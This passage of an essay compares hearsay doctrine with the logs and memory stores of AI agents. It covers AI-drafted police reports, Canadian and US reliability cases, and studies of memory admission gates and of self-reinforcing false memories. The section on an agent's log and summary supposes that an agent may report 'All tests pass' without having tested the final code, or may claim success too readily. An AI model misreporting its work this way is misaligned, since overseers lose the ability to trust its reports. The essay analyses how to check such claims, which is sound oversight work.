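Draft One has some protection against careless review. It inserts prompts for missing details, which the officer has to fill in or delete before continuing. An optional setting also plants obvious errors in each draft, so that an officer who hasn't read it cannot submit it. The sheriff's office in neighbouring Summit County considered this setting essential but found that it used up much of the time the software saved, and decided not to buy the product. Heber City had the setting turned off, and Sever told the Park Record that he hadn't known about it. Techdirt quotes a report that cites Axon's chief executive as saying most agencies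 leave it off.

Sever relied on further review by a supervisor and the records department. These reviewers can catch an error like the frog, or a missing date. But they weren't at the scene, so unless they watch the footage, their approval adds as little evidence as that of the senior officers in Birmingham. In May 2026 Sever told KPCW, in *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, that a report that once took an hour now took about ten minutes, and that the AI's reports were better than what his officers used to write. They may well be more complete, since tired officers leave things out, but determining whether they are more accurate would require comparing them with the footage.

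The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, decided not to accept any police narratives produced with AI assistance, according to EFF. The office wrote in a memo that it did not fear technology and hoped such reports would become reliable.

### What California requires

California chose disclosure and record-keeping instead. Its law, SB 524, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires every police agency to have a policy on official reports written wholly or partly by AI. Such a report must name each AI program used and state prominently that it "was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence". The officer who prepared it must sign it, verifying that they reviewed the contents and that the facts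 are true and correct. Utah also has a law on the subject.

The agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines a first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". For the same period, the agency must maintain an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report.

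The disclosure alone would do little, because a defence lawyer would learn that AI wrote some of the report but not which sentences. The retained draft is more useful because the lawyer can compare it with the signed version and see what the officer changed. If both versions contain "the man reached for his waistband" but the footage shows him reaching for his phone, the lawyer can also show that the software introduced the error and the officer approved it.

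Axon defends deleting drafts by saying that police have long kept only the final, approved report. This reasonably describes the old practice, but the reason for it is weaker when AI writes the draft. An officer who revises her own draft is the source of both versions, whereas when a model writes the first version, the draft may be the only document that shows which words were the model's and which were hers.

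SB 524 also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, so a lawyer could not treat it as a prior inconsistent statement by the officer. This is sensible, because the officer hadn't said anything yet. The software's words become the officer's when she signs the official report, so the law depends heavily on how carefully she reads it before signing.

The statute's minimum requirements do not include listing individual edits in the audit trail or showing how long the officer spent on the review. The statute also does not expressly require the agency to keep later AI drafts. If an officer generates several versions from the same footage and uses the fourth, the agency could comply by keeping only the first. EFF had found a related problem with Draft One, where nobody could tell whether the AI had interpreted the same audio differently each time.

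### An agent's log and its summary

The conditions for business records also work well for sorting the files an AI agent leaves behind. Suppose the coding agent at the online shop works on the payment bug for an hour. The surrounding software logs each command with its time and output. At the end, the agent writes, "Fixed the payment bug. All tests pass."

| Condition | Raw tool log | Agent's summary |
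|---|---|---|
| Made at or near the time | Yes, entry by entry | Soon afterwards, but from whatever is still in the context window |
| By someone with knowledge | No person is involved; software copies the output directly | The agent read the results, but may add inferences |
| Regular activity and practice | Yes, for every command | Often, for every task |
| A witness can explain the process | An engineer can describe the logging software | An engineer can supply the prompt and context, but not say why the model chose these words |
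| No sign of untrustworthiness | Yes, if the log is complete and the agent cannot edit it | Doubtful, because the summary reports on the agent's own success |

The log meets most of the conditions. Its one clear departure is that it has no human observer, which removes the dangers of failing memory and insincerity. The summary has the same weakness as the engineer's statement in *Palmer*, because its main use is to persuade someone that the work is finished. Writing one after every task doesn't make it more reliable. An agent faces no lawsuit, but it may have learned to report success too readily if its training rewarded answers that people approved of.

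Judge Clark's objection applies here too. Every status report reflects on whoever wrote it, and a team that ignored all of them would have to read every log in full. The cases about doctors' reports suggest a better approach, which is to consider whether a statement favours its author. A reader has less reason to suspect an agent of favouring itself when it reports that it could not fix the bug than when it reports success, so the claim of success is the one to check against the log first.

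The hearsay exception for recorded recollection does not cover the summary in a later session. A new session resembles a forgetful witness with her notes, but Rule 803(5) requires that the notes accurately reflect what the witness once knew. A witness can testify that she was always careful with her notes, while a session that begins with an empty context window has no basis for that assurance.

The log also preserves other people's claims, but it proves only that the colleague's message about the payment server arrived and what it contained. Like the people at the intersection in 1930, the colleague had no particular duty to get the matter right. An entry in the shop's change register would be better evidence if the engineer who altered the server had to complete it at the time. Both the message and the entry would appear in the log as tool results, so a memory system that marked every tool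 result as a first-hand claim would treat them alike.

Under Rule 803(7), a party may also use the absence of an entry in a record as evidence that an event never occurred, if the organisation regularly recorded events of that kind and nothing suggests that the record is untrustworthy. Similarly, if the agent reports that all tests pass, but a complete log contains no test run after its last edit, it never tested the final version of the code.

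## R v Bradshaw and the tests for a reliable statement

The exceptions for business records and excited utterances cover whole categories of statements, so a judge applying one does not have to decide whether the particular statement is likely to be true. Some statements fit no category but are still the best evidence available. Canadian judges may admit such a statement if the party offering it shows, on a balance of probabilities, that it is both necessary and reliable. Necessity is usually easy to show, because the declarant has died or will not testify. Reliability is harder to show, and in *R v Bradshaw* (2017) the Supreme Court of Canada decided how far other evidence can help prove it.

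Police suspected Roy Thielen of shooting two people dead in British Columbia. They ran a "Mr. Big" operation, in which undercover officers pose as a criminal gang and encourage the suspect to confess to its boss. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2017) records three versions of Thielen's story. He told one undercover officer that he had shot both victims. He then told Mr. Big that he had shot one and that Robert Bradshaw had shot the other. After his arrest, he re-enacted the murders for the police on video and implicated Bradshaw in both.

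Prosecutors charged both men with first-degree murder. Thielen pleaded guilty to second-degree murder and refused to testify at Bradshaw's trial, so the prosecution offered the video instead. The trial judge admitted it and the jury convicted Bradshaw. The provincial Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to two.

### Procedural and substantive reliability

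The Supreme Court of Canada had set out two ways to show reliability in an earlier case, *R. v. Khelawon* (2006). A statement has procedural reliability if the jury can adequately test it without questioning the declarant at the time, for example by using a transcript of cross-examination at an earlier hearing. The judge then doesn't have to consider whether the statement is likely to be true, because the jury can work that out. A statement has substantive reliability if the circumstances in which the declarant made it, or other evidence, make it so trustworthy that cross-examination would add little.

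In *Khelawon*, a cook at a retirement home found a resident badly injured in his room, with his belongings packed in garbage bags. He told her that the manager had beaten him and threatened to kill him. He repeated this to the police on video but died before the trial. A doctor had found three broken ribs and bruises that could have come from a beating or a fall. The resident's medical records described him as paranoid, and the defence argued that the cook had influenced him because the manager had ended her employment.

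Four other residents had also accused the manager, and the trial judge relied heavily on how similar their accounts were. The Supreme Court excluded the video. It accepted that similar accounts could support a statement in some cases, but the other residents' statements had even more serious problems than the one in the video. It also noted that the prosecution could have had the resident's evidence taken before he died, with the manager or his lawyer present. An AI agent's session also ends, so the best time to save its log and context is when the agent writes a claim down.

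Under either test, the judge decides only whether a statement meets the threshold for admission. The jury decides later, with all the evidence before it, whether to believe the statement.

### Evidence that rules out other explanations

The majority in *Bradshaw* held that the evidence matching Thielen's video re-enactment did not help show that it was reliable. Thielen had correctly described the weather on the night of the murders, and forensic evidence matched his account of how they unfolded. But he would have known about the weather and the shootings whether or not Bradshaw was with him. The prosecution needed the video to prove that Bradshaw took part, and the danger was that Thielen had lied about that. He had changed his story, and he had a motive to play down his own guilt.

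Other evidence therefore counts towards admission only if it leaves the declarant's truthfulness or accuracy as "the only likely explanation" for the statement. The Court told trial judges to take four steps:

1. Identify the parts of the statement that the party wants to prove true.
2. Identify the specific hearsay dangers in those parts.
3. Consider other explanations for the statement, including speculative ones.
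4. Decide whether the other evidence rules those explanations out.

In terms of likelihood ratios, the weather evidence has a ratio of about 1 on the question that mattered:

$$\frac{P(\text{Thielen describes the weather correctly} \mid \text{Bradshaw took part})}{P(\text{Thielen describes the weather correctly} \mid \text{Bradshaw did not})} \approx 1$$

A ratio of 1 leaves the probability where it was, however impressive the match looks.

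The prosecution also had recordings of Bradshaw admitting his part. These did bear on the right question, but the majority doubted that the admissions were trustworthy, and held that only trustworthy evidence can support a statement. The prosecution could still use such evidence at trial to prove Bradshaw's guilt directly.

Justices Moldaver and Côté dissented. They thought that the admissions, telephone records and forensic evidence strongly supported Thielen's account, and that he had hardly shifted the blame, since he implicated himself in two murders. They also thought the jury had some means of testing the video, because the defence could cross-examine the officers who had taken Thielen's earlier, inconsistent statements. In their view, a statement with some reliability of each kind could qualify on the two combined. The trial judge had also warned the jury about hearsay, but the majority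 replied that a warning does not help jurors who have no means of evaluating the statement.

Canadian law professors Chris Hunt and Micah Rankin found the majority's test too strict, according to Thompson Rivers University's *Chris Hunt and Micah Rankin on hearsay* (2018). They also advised caution about combining the two kinds of reliability, so they did not fully side with the dissent.

Prosecutors can meet the test. In *R. v. Larue* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the admission of statements by another key witness, who had refused to testify at a murder trial. Law Times' *Only likely explanation for co-accused’s hearsay statements was truthfulness* explains that she had implicated Larue while talking to undercover officers she believed were criminals. DNA linked Larue to the handle of a bat, and his own statements to undercover officers were strikingly similar to hers. This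 evidence concerned the accused, unlike the weather evidence in *Bradshaw*.

### Idaho v. Wright and Rule 807

American courts have disagreed about whether other evidence should count. In *Idaho v. Wright* (1990), a child-abuse case, a doctor testified about what a very young girl had told him. He had asked leading questions, had not videotaped the interview, and had a preconceived idea of what she should say. The O'Connor Institute's *Idaho v. Wright* adds that a picture he drew during the questioning had been thrown away, and that his notes described no changes in the child's manner.

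Idaho argued that other evidence of abuse supported the girl's statements. By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider that evidence, holding that the statements' trustworthiness had to come from how she came to make them. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, prosecutors could get an unreliable statement admitted, even one made under duress, by "bootstrapping on the trustworthiness of other evidence at trial". Justice O'Connor also observed that medical signs of abuse do not show who the abuser was, and that jurors may trust a whole statement because part of it checks out. Thielen's accurate account of the weather could likewise lead jurors to trust the rest of his statement.

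Justice Kennedy answered in dissent that people ordinarily decide whether to believe someone by checking the story against other facts. In its *Brief For The United States As Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, the U.S. Department of Justice had similarly urged courts to consider all the surrounding circumstances. Kennedy's account of how people find things out is persuasive. O'Connor's examples show that a match between a statement and other facts needs care, but some matches may still be useful.

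The Canadian court at first followed *Wright*, citing it in 2000 when it told trial judges to ignore corroboration, but it reversed this position in *Khelawon*. The ban was inconsistent with one of the Court's earlier cases, in which a complainant and the accused had independently given strikingly similar accounts. The Court had reasoned that the only likely explanation was that both were telling the truth. In *Bradshaw*, the Court later turned that reasoning into a general test.

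American federal law has moved in the same direction. Rule 807, the residual exception, covers hearsay that fits none of the listed exceptions. Since December 2019, it has required judges to consider any corroborating evidence along with the circumstances in which the declarant made the statement. The statement must also prove its point better than any other evidence the party could reasonably obtain. Rule 807 is less demanding than *Bradshaw* because a judge may give some weight to corroboration that leaves another explanation open.

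### Crawford's objection to reliability tests

In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court's main objection to reliability tests was that they had let in testimonial statements that the right to confront witnesses was plainly meant to keep out. The Court also found the tests unpredictable, as the case itself showed. Michael Crawford had stabbed a man who, he said, had tried to rape his wife, Sylvia. He claimed self-defence, so it mattered whether the man had reached for a weapon first. Sylvia did not testify because of the state's marital privilege, and the prosecution played her recorded statement to the police. The trial court found the statement reliable. An appeals court applied a nine-factor test and disagreed, but the state's highest court found it reliable because it matched her husband's statement.

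Justice Scalia collected other examples. One court trusted a statement because it was detailed, and another because its incriminating part was fleeting. One court found a statement more reliable because the speaker was in custody and facing charges, and another because the speaker was neither in custody nor a suspect. He compared skipping cross-examination because testimony is obviously reliable to skipping a jury trial because the defendant is obviously guilty. Popham had reasoned in much the same way when he refused to send for Cobham.

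In *Khelawon*, the Supreme Court of Canada offered a reply by describing cross-examination as a means to a fair trial, and a fair trial also serves society's interest in finding the truth. If a witness has died, a court that insists on cross-examination loses whatever the witness knew. Fixed categories also have uncertain boundaries. *Crawford* declined to define "testimonial" fully, and twenty years later, in *Smith v. Arizona*, the US Supreme Court was still sending that question back to a state court.

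The four steps in *Bradshaw* give judges less freedom than nine loose factors do, but the rulings are still hard to predict. In *R v Charles* (2024), a witness gave the police a statement, and a search of the witness's home turned up pistols. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief*, the trial judge applied the test and found that the only likely explanation for the statement was that the witness was telling the truth. A majority of the Court of Appeal upheld that ruling. The Supreme Court quashed the convictions because the result of the search did not meet the *Bradshaw* criteria. Law360 Canada's *Split SCC quashes convictions, orders new trial in judgment on hearsay* reports that all seven Supreme Court judges used the *Bradshaw* approach but split on the outcome.

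### An admission gate for agent memory

A program might seem more predictable than a judge, since it can apply one fixed threshold to every claim. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, describe an admission gate of this kind for an agent's memory store. Each time the agent is about to store a claim, the gate gives a language model the claim and a source text, and prompts it to rate how strongly the text supports the claim. A score of 0 means that the text contradicts the claim or doesn't support it at all, 0.5 means partial support, and 1 means full support. The prompt tells the model not to use outside knowledge. The gate repeats the prompt *K* times and takes the average:

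$$\hat{p}(m \mid c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

Here *m* is the claim, *c* is the source text and each *s* is a score. The claim enters memory if the average score reaches a threshold. Zhang and Li recommend a threshold of 0.7 with five samples. Suppose the coding agent at the online shop tries to store "The server change broke the payment test", and the model, given the log and the chat message, returns scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The average is 0.58, so the gate rejects the claim.

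The idea behind the gate is sound. Earlier gates scored claims on whether they were new, recent or likely to be useful. Zhang and Li point out that "Alice graduated in 2015" and "Alice graduated in 2012" score equally well on those measures, whichever is true.

They tested the gate on three collections in which exactly half of the candidate claims were false, so half of the claims in a store without a gate would be false. The synthetic collection uses five short texts, such as a recipe and a library record. The other two use real conversations. LoCoMo contains exchanges of 400 to 700 messages, and MSC contains shorter chats in which the speakers state facts about themselves more directly. The table gives the percentage of admitted claims that were false and the percentage of true claims that the gate rejected.

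| Model | Synthetic: false | LoCoMo: false | LoCoMo: true claims rejected | MSC: false | MSC: true claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.2 | 34.1 | 42 | 36.7 | 7 |
| Gemma4-31B | 3.4 | 18.9 | 40 | 26.9 | 7 |
| Llama4-Scout | 14.0 | 29.7 | 48 | 40.0 | 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 19.0 | 32 | 32.1 | 7 |

On the synthetic texts, the gate rejected no true claims with any model. Gemma and Scout ran with a threshold that rose from 0.4 to 0.8 as the memory filled. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, Scout's figure on the synthetic texts fell from 14.0 to 0.3 per cent.

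The synthetic result is weak evidence about ordinary use, because some of the false claims in that collection just have "which is incorrect" added at the end or replace "MIT" with "Another". Zhang and Li themselves treat 1.2 per cent as a near-ideal upper bound on performance.

The percentages for Qwen on LoCoMo mean that the gate admitted 29 of 50 true claims and 15 of 50 false ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.58/0.30, or about 1.9. On MSC the ratio is about 1.7. In practice far fewer than half of the candidates would be false, which changes the trade-off. Suppose an agent wants to store 100 claims, 10 of them false. At the LoCoMo rates the gate would keep out seven false claims and 38 true ones, and the share of false entries in memory would fall from 10 per cent to about 5. At the MSC rates it would keep out about five false claims and seven true ones, a much better trade-off.

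The fixed threshold doesn't make the outcome predictable either. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, 19 per cent of what entered memory on LoCoMo was false, against 34 per cent with Qwen at the same threshold. Whoever chooses the model now has the discretion that Scalia distrusted in judges.

### What the gate compared each claim with

In the gate's definition, *c* is the text from which the agent extracted the claim. In the tests on real conversations, the gate instead scored each claim against related entries it looked up in memory. The agent first read a whole conversation into memory, and the researchers then added the true facts directly, bypassing the gate. They then presented each fact as a new chat message, once in its true form and once with a single detail changed, such as Caroline having moved from Germany instead of Sweden. Scoring the claim against the message itself would hardly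 have worked, because a message saying that Caroline came from Germany fully supports the claim that she did.

So on real conversations the gate measured whether a claim agreed with what the memory already held. This works if the memory is right and nothing has changed. But the prompt scores a claim 0 whether the text contradicts it or doesn't mention it, so the gate would tend to reject new information. If a store held "Alice was promoted to admin" and a user then reported that she was a viewer again, the gate would probably reject the correction. In a store already mostly false, it would favour claims that fit the errors. This is the bootstrapping that *Wright* warned against, and it also fails the requirement in *Bradshaw* that the supporting evidence itself be trustworthy.

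Even with the true facts in memory, Qwen rejected 42 per cent of the true claims on LoCoMo. Zhang and Li attribute this to facts that the conversations state only indirectly or across many messages. That can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers had put a plain statement of each fact into the store. The search may have missed that statement, or the agent may have extracted some other detail from the message. For example, the claim that Calvin went to a car show with his dad scored 0 and was rejected. Qwen also accepted some false claims. For example, it accepted "Melanie is into pottery" because the memory listed pottery among her hobbies.

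### One model, five answers

Repeated prompting helps if the model's mistakes are random. Let σ² be the variance of the error in a single score and ρ the correlation between the errors in any two scores. The variance of the error in the average is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

The same model reading the same text will often misread it in the same way, so errors across samples are often correlated. If the errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and five samples reduce the variance to a fifth. If ρ is 0.9, five samples reduce it only to 92 per cent, and ten samples to 91 per cent.

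The synthetic results fit this pattern. With the rising threshold, Qwen's memory was 6.9 per cent false with one sample and 5.6 per cent false with ten, while Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.2 per cent false with either. Zhang and Li also tried a single yes-or-no question, scored by the probability the model gave to each answer. With Qwen, this took about 28 milliseconds per claim, against about 342 for five samples, and did better on the synthetic texts. But on LoCoMo it left 40.0 per cent of Qwen's entries false, compared with 34.1 per cent for five samples. The two methods differ in wording as well as in the number of samples, so we can't attribute the gap to repetition alone.

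Five matching answers would not satisfy *Bradshaw*, because the model could have made the same mistake five times or correctly read a text that is wrong. The gate can rule out a narrower explanation, that the agent changed a detail when it wrote the claim down. If the text gives 2012 and the claim gives 2015, comparing the two is as useful as checking a police report against the body-camera recording. Zhang and Li therefore recommend the gate for claims taken from documents and tool results. They also warn that users may assume someone has verified a memory when it has only passed the gate.

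For the payment claim, the four steps lead to a different check. The key word is "broke", and the danger is a faulty inference, since an expired certificate or the agent's own edit could have caused the same failure. A server record can prove that someone changed the address overnight, but like the weather in *Bradshaw*, it doesn't settle the disputed point, which is whether the change caused the failure. An engineer could instead restore only the old server configuration. If the test then passes several times, and fails again whenever the new configuration returns, neither the certificate nor the edit can explain the difference, because both stayed the same throughout.

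### Two reports or one

Corroboration from separate sources can be very strong. In the Birmingham calculation, one report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised a claim's chance of being true from 20 to 50 per cent, because it multiplied the odds of 1 to 4 by 4. If an independent report with the same ratio agrees, the odds rise again:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 4 \times 4 = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 80\%$$

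Independence here means that, once it is settled whether the claim is true, the content of one report tells nothing further about the content of the other. Two reports fail this condition if they have the same evidence root, the original observation from which they descend. If the author of the later report simply copied the earlier one, it would say "yes" whether or not the claim was true. Its likelihood ratio, given the earlier report, is 1:

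$$\frac{1}{4} \times 4 \times 1 = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 50\%$$

Many real cases lie in between. Suppose the later source copies the earlier one with probability *q* and otherwise makes its own observation, which is right 80 per cent of the time. After an earlier "yes", its own "yes" has the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{q + 0.8(1-q)}{q + 0.2(1-q)}$$

| Chance of copying | Likelihood ratio of the later report | Chance that the claim is true |
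|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

Even occasional copying therefore removes much of the value of agreement. If two reports are independent, a match on a specific detail, such as a date, is stronger evidence than a match on a yes-or-no answer, because two mistaken people would seldom choose the same wrong date. This is why the Canadian court gave so much weight to the matching accounts of the complainant and the accused. A matching date adds nothing if one report was copied from the other, because copying reproduces the details too.

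An agent's memory can easily duplicate a report. Consolidation might turn the colleague's message about the payment server into one entry, and a sub-agent's summary of the same chat might become another. A later session that retrieved both and treated them as separate reports would raise a 20 per cent chance to 80 per cent, when one person's remark justified only 50. To avoid this, a model would have to detect that the entries share a source, which is unlikely if neither records where it came from.

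## An agent that reads its own notes and repeats its own errors

A witness who has told the same story ten times may have told the same lie ten times. Courts are therefore wary when a party tries to support its witness by proving that she said the same thing before the trial. Federal Rule 801(d)(1)(B) allows such a prior consistent statement only in answer to an attack on her. The usual attack is that she made her story up recently, or that pressure or self-interest shaped it. (Since 2014 the rule has also covered other attacks, such as a claim that she has a poor memory.)

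The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tome v. United States* (1995) settled how early the statement has to be. Prosecutors charged Matthew Tome with sexually abusing his four-year-old daughter while she was in his custody. The allegation came out when she was on holiday with her mother, and the defence argued that it was invented so that she would not have to go back. The girl testified, and the prosecution called six witnesses to repeat what she had told them while staying with her mother, to show that she had not made it up.

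If she had a motive to lie, she already had it when she spoke to all six. The Court held, five to four, that the rule admits only statements made before the alleged motive arose. A later statement is about as likely whether the accusation is true or invented, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that a later statement can still be informative, for example if the speaker had an even stronger reason to tell the truth at the time.

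The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, lists four requirements. The witness must testify and face cross-examination, someone must have accused her of fabrication or bias, her earlier statement must match her testimony, and she must have made that statement before the alleged motive to lie arose. Lawyers can disagree about when a motive began. In *Prieto v. United States*, according to a Justice Department brief, the defence argued that a witness named Palacios already had a motive before he made his statement.

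A false entry in an AI agent's memory can affect everything the agent writes afterwards, even though the agent has no motive like winning a custody dispute. For example, the online shop's coding agent might retrieve "The server change broke the payment test" and repeat it in an incident summary, which is also saved to the memory store. A later session would then find two entries that agree. The relevant date here is when the error entered the store. An entry written after that date may only repeat the faulty note, while an earlier one cannot have come from it, though it may be wrong for some other reason.

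### Answering from its own answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured what happens when an agent keeps reading its own notes and repeating its own errors. They invented companies, such as Baldrix Holdings, and gave each a figure, such as 68.91 million, that no model could have learned or guessed. The false version of each figure differed by one digit.

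At the start, the store holds ten records about one company, and in the main experiment nine of them are false. At each step, the software picks eight records at random, asks the model for the figure and adds the model's answer to the store as a new record. This happens 150 times, and no records are removed. The prompt neither gives the right figure nor warns that a record might be wrong.

The researchers describe each model by its copy function, which is the chance that the model gives a false answer when a share φ of the records it has just read are false:

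$$\gamma(\varphi) = P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{share } \varphi \text{ of the retrieved records is false})$$

They counted from the logs how often each model answered falsely after reading each number of false records, from zero to eight, rather than fitting this function to the results.

At the first step, only one of the ten records is true. The model reads eight of them, so seven of those it reads are false 80 per cent of the time, and all eight are false the rest of the time. Its answer is then added to the records. If the answer is false, 10 of the 11 records are false, or 91 per cent. If it is right, 9 of the 11 are false, or 82 per cent. The table shows two runs of Gemma 3 27B with different companies.

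| Step | First run: false records read | Answer | Store afterwards | Second run: false records read | Answer | Store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | true | 9 of 11 false | 7 of 8 | false | 10 of 11 false |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | true | 9 of 12 false | 7 of 8 | false | 11 of 12 false |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | false | 10 of 13 false | 8 of 8 | false | 12 of 13 false |
| 4 | 6 of 8 | true | 10 of 14 false | 7 of 8 | false | 13 of 14 false |
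| 150 | 2 of 8 | true | 11 of 160 false | 8 of 8 | false | 159 of 160 false |

Both runs began with the same mix of evidence but diverged at the first answer. In the first run, the model gave the right figure 148 times out of 150. In the second run it never did, and the only true record left was the one the researchers had put there.

### Mostly clean or mostly false

Most runs ended near one of these extremes. The researchers ran five open-weight models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on 44 companies each, for a total of 220 runs. Of these, 39 ended with at most 31 per cent of the store false, 173 with at least 51 per cent false, and only eight in between. The average over all runs was 79 per cent false, but only 18 runs finished within ten percentage points of it.

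To see why the middle is so empty, suppose the store has *n* records and a share *f* of them are false. Let *g* be the chance that the next answer is false, averaged over the different sets of eight that the model might read. The expected change in the false share is then

$$\frac{nf + g}{n+1} - f = \frac{g - f}{n+1}$$

The share of false entries in the store tends to rise when the model's rate of producing falsehoods, *g*, is higher than that share. If *g* were constant, the share would move towards it. When the researchers replaced the model with a coin that came up "false" 30 per cent of the time whatever the store contained, 113 of 300 runs ended with between 35 and 50 per cent of entries false. Only 7 of the 220 runs with real models ended in that range.

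With a real model, *g* isn't constant, because the copy function rises with the number of false records the model reads. A false answer makes the next set of eight slightly worse, which makes another false answer more likely, and a true answer does the reverse. The researchers tested this explanation by replacing each model with a program that answered at random according to the model's measured copy function. On the same 44 companies, the program's rate of ending mostly false was within nine percentage points of the model's for all five models.

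This doesn't explain everything. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction in which the false share had moved by the second step predicted where the run would end. An early entry counts for more, because one record in 11 changes the share more than one in 150. But the store was still small enough for a run to reverse completely until about step 49, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain why the outcome was so often settled so early. The runs also differed almost as much when the store began with 80 records as when it began with 10, although the researchers had expected a larger starting store to reduce the spread.

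It is also unfair to blame a model for following nine false records out of ten. The prompt gave no indication of which figure was right, and a person who took the records for independent reports would choose the majority figure too. The runs that started with only one false record in ten are more worrying, because Gemma still ended mostly false in 10 of 20.

The 220 runs are also not fully independent tests, because the models tended to fail on the same companies. In a related experiment with nine companies, all five models ended fairly clean on the same five and mostly false on the other four.

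### Real capitals and larger models

A model has no prior knowledge of an invented company to check its notes against, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 36 real places and their capitals, using another real capital as the planted falsehood. Prior knowledge made the models less likely to repeat the falsehood, but they still often did. When all eight records gave the wrong city, the models repeated it 71 per cent of the time for the least familiar places and 41 per cent for the most familiar, compared with every time for the invented companies.

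The researchers also tested a threshold for when a rare falsehood will spread. If a small share *f* of the store is false, a set of eight contains a false record with a chance of about 8*f*. If the model copies a lone false record with probability *c*, it writes a new falsehood with a chance of about 8*fc*. The false share grows if

$$8fc > f, \quad \text{that is, if } c > \tfrac{1}{8}$$

So a model that resists a lone false record six times out of seven will still increase the share of false records in the store. This threshold correctly predicted whether that share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs with real capitals.

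Chen and colleagues expected larger models to do better, and predicted in writing beforehand that fewer than half of these models' runs would end with mostly false records. When nine in ten records were false at the start, the records ended mostly false in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 20 with GPT-4o. Neither is a current model, so the result shows only that being larger and more capable did not help models of that generation.

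### When to check

The researchers then tried to keep errors out of the store. They first gave the agent 15 checks in 150 steps. At each check, the software wrote the true figure into the store instead of the model's answer. Only the timing of the checks varied. Each row of the table covers 15 runs.

| When the checks came | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| In the first 15 steps | 3 |
| Spread evenly | 5 |
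| In the last 15 steps | 6 |
| Never | 7 |

Adding a true record to a store of *n* records multiplies the false share by *n*/(*n* + 1), so true records help most when the store is small. Adding 15 at the start cuts the false share from 9 in 10 to 9 in 25, or 36 per cent, and from then on the model mostly reads true records. Adding 15 at the end only cuts it from 144 in 145 to 144 in 160, or 90 per cent, and by then the agent has already given its wrong answers.

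Tripling the number of checks to 45 widened the gap between early and late checks. One run in 15 ended mostly false with early checks, compared with 7 in 15 with late checks or none. These numbers are small, and the three companies were easy ones, since 79 per cent of unchecked runs ended mostly false in the larger sample. The researchers found the same order when they repeated the comparison on 44 companies. With 45 checks, the final false share averaged 59 per cent of its possible maximum when the checks came early, 67 per cent when they were evenly spaced and 77 per cent when they came late.

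For the payment example, this favours rerunning the test with the old configuration before the agent stores its conclusion, rather than after a month of notes that repeat it. The experiment is weaker evidence about errors added later, because its own errors were in the store from the start.

### A majority vote and a label

Another safeguard is to admit an answer only if it agrees with most of the records the model has just read. This works well when one record in ten is false. At most one of the eight records the model reads is then false, so the majority is always right and no new falsehood gets in. But when nine in ten are false, the majority is always wrong. The rule then rejects every correct answer and admits every repetition of the planted figure, so the store can never recover.

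The results matched this reasoning for all five models. In a further test of three models, the final false share averaged between 73 and 93 per cent without the gate and 99 per cent with it for every model. The gate had stopped models from going against their notes, the only thing that sometimes saved a run. Zhang and Li's gate also compared new claims with existing memory in its tests on conversations, but it prompts a model with a different question, and Chen and colleagues caution that their result covers only the simple majority rule.

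Disagreement among an agent's answers is more useful as a warning of error than as a way to choose the right answer by vote. The researchers filled stores with records, 90 per cent of them false, and asked four models each question eight times, with a new random set of records each time. A single answer was right only 13 to 23 per cent of the time. But for 63 to 75 per cent of the questions, at least one of the eight answers was right, so the answers conflicted. An agent that noticed the conflict could look for outside evidence without deciding which answer to believe. This works less well once nearly all the records are false. If only one record in 160 is true, a random set of eight records includes it 5 per cent of the time, and at least one of eight such sets includes it about a third of the time.

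The researchers also labelled each record with its origin. They had predicted that the labels would reduce contamination in at least four of the five models when most records were false, but this happened in only two, or three when compared with a better baseline. One model's rate of copying fell from 80 to 22 per cent, while another's rose from 31 to 58. Labels helped when they corresponded to whether the records were true. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that they carried no information, the results were closer to those for misleading labels than to the midpoint between the results for misleading and accurate ones.

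In this loop, you can't tell much about whether a record is true from the fact that the agent wrote it, because the agent's answers are only as good as what it has read. Even if the agent perfectly ignored its own entries, it would still rely on the original ten records. Ignoring its entries would help a lot if one of those records were false, but not at all if nine were. *Tome* has a similar limit. Excluding the girl's later statements keeps six repetitions from looking like six pieces of evidence, but the jury still has to decide whether the accusation is true.

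### What a real memory store does differently

The main limit of the experiment is that its store never deletes anything. Real memory systems often merge, replace or drop entries. A late check is much more valuable if it can remove 144 false records instead of adding 15 true ones beside them, but deletion can also remove the last true record, which was impossible here.

Random retrieval is the other large simplification. When Chen and colleagues switched to a search that ranks records by similarity of meaning, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53 to 3 per cent if the store started with one false record in ten, but rose from 93 to 100 per cent if it started with nine. The search cannot favour the true figure, because it compares records with the question, which doesn't contain the disputed digit. In a trial, the search returned the same eight records on 59 consecutive steps,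 so the agent hardly read its new notes, and the store's first few records determined whether it ended mostly true or mostly false. These figures come from two models and ten companies.

The experiment also does not show how often this happens to agents in use. A working agent has many topics in its memory, reads new evidence between notes, and may never be asked the same question 150 times.

### Lessons from bad luck

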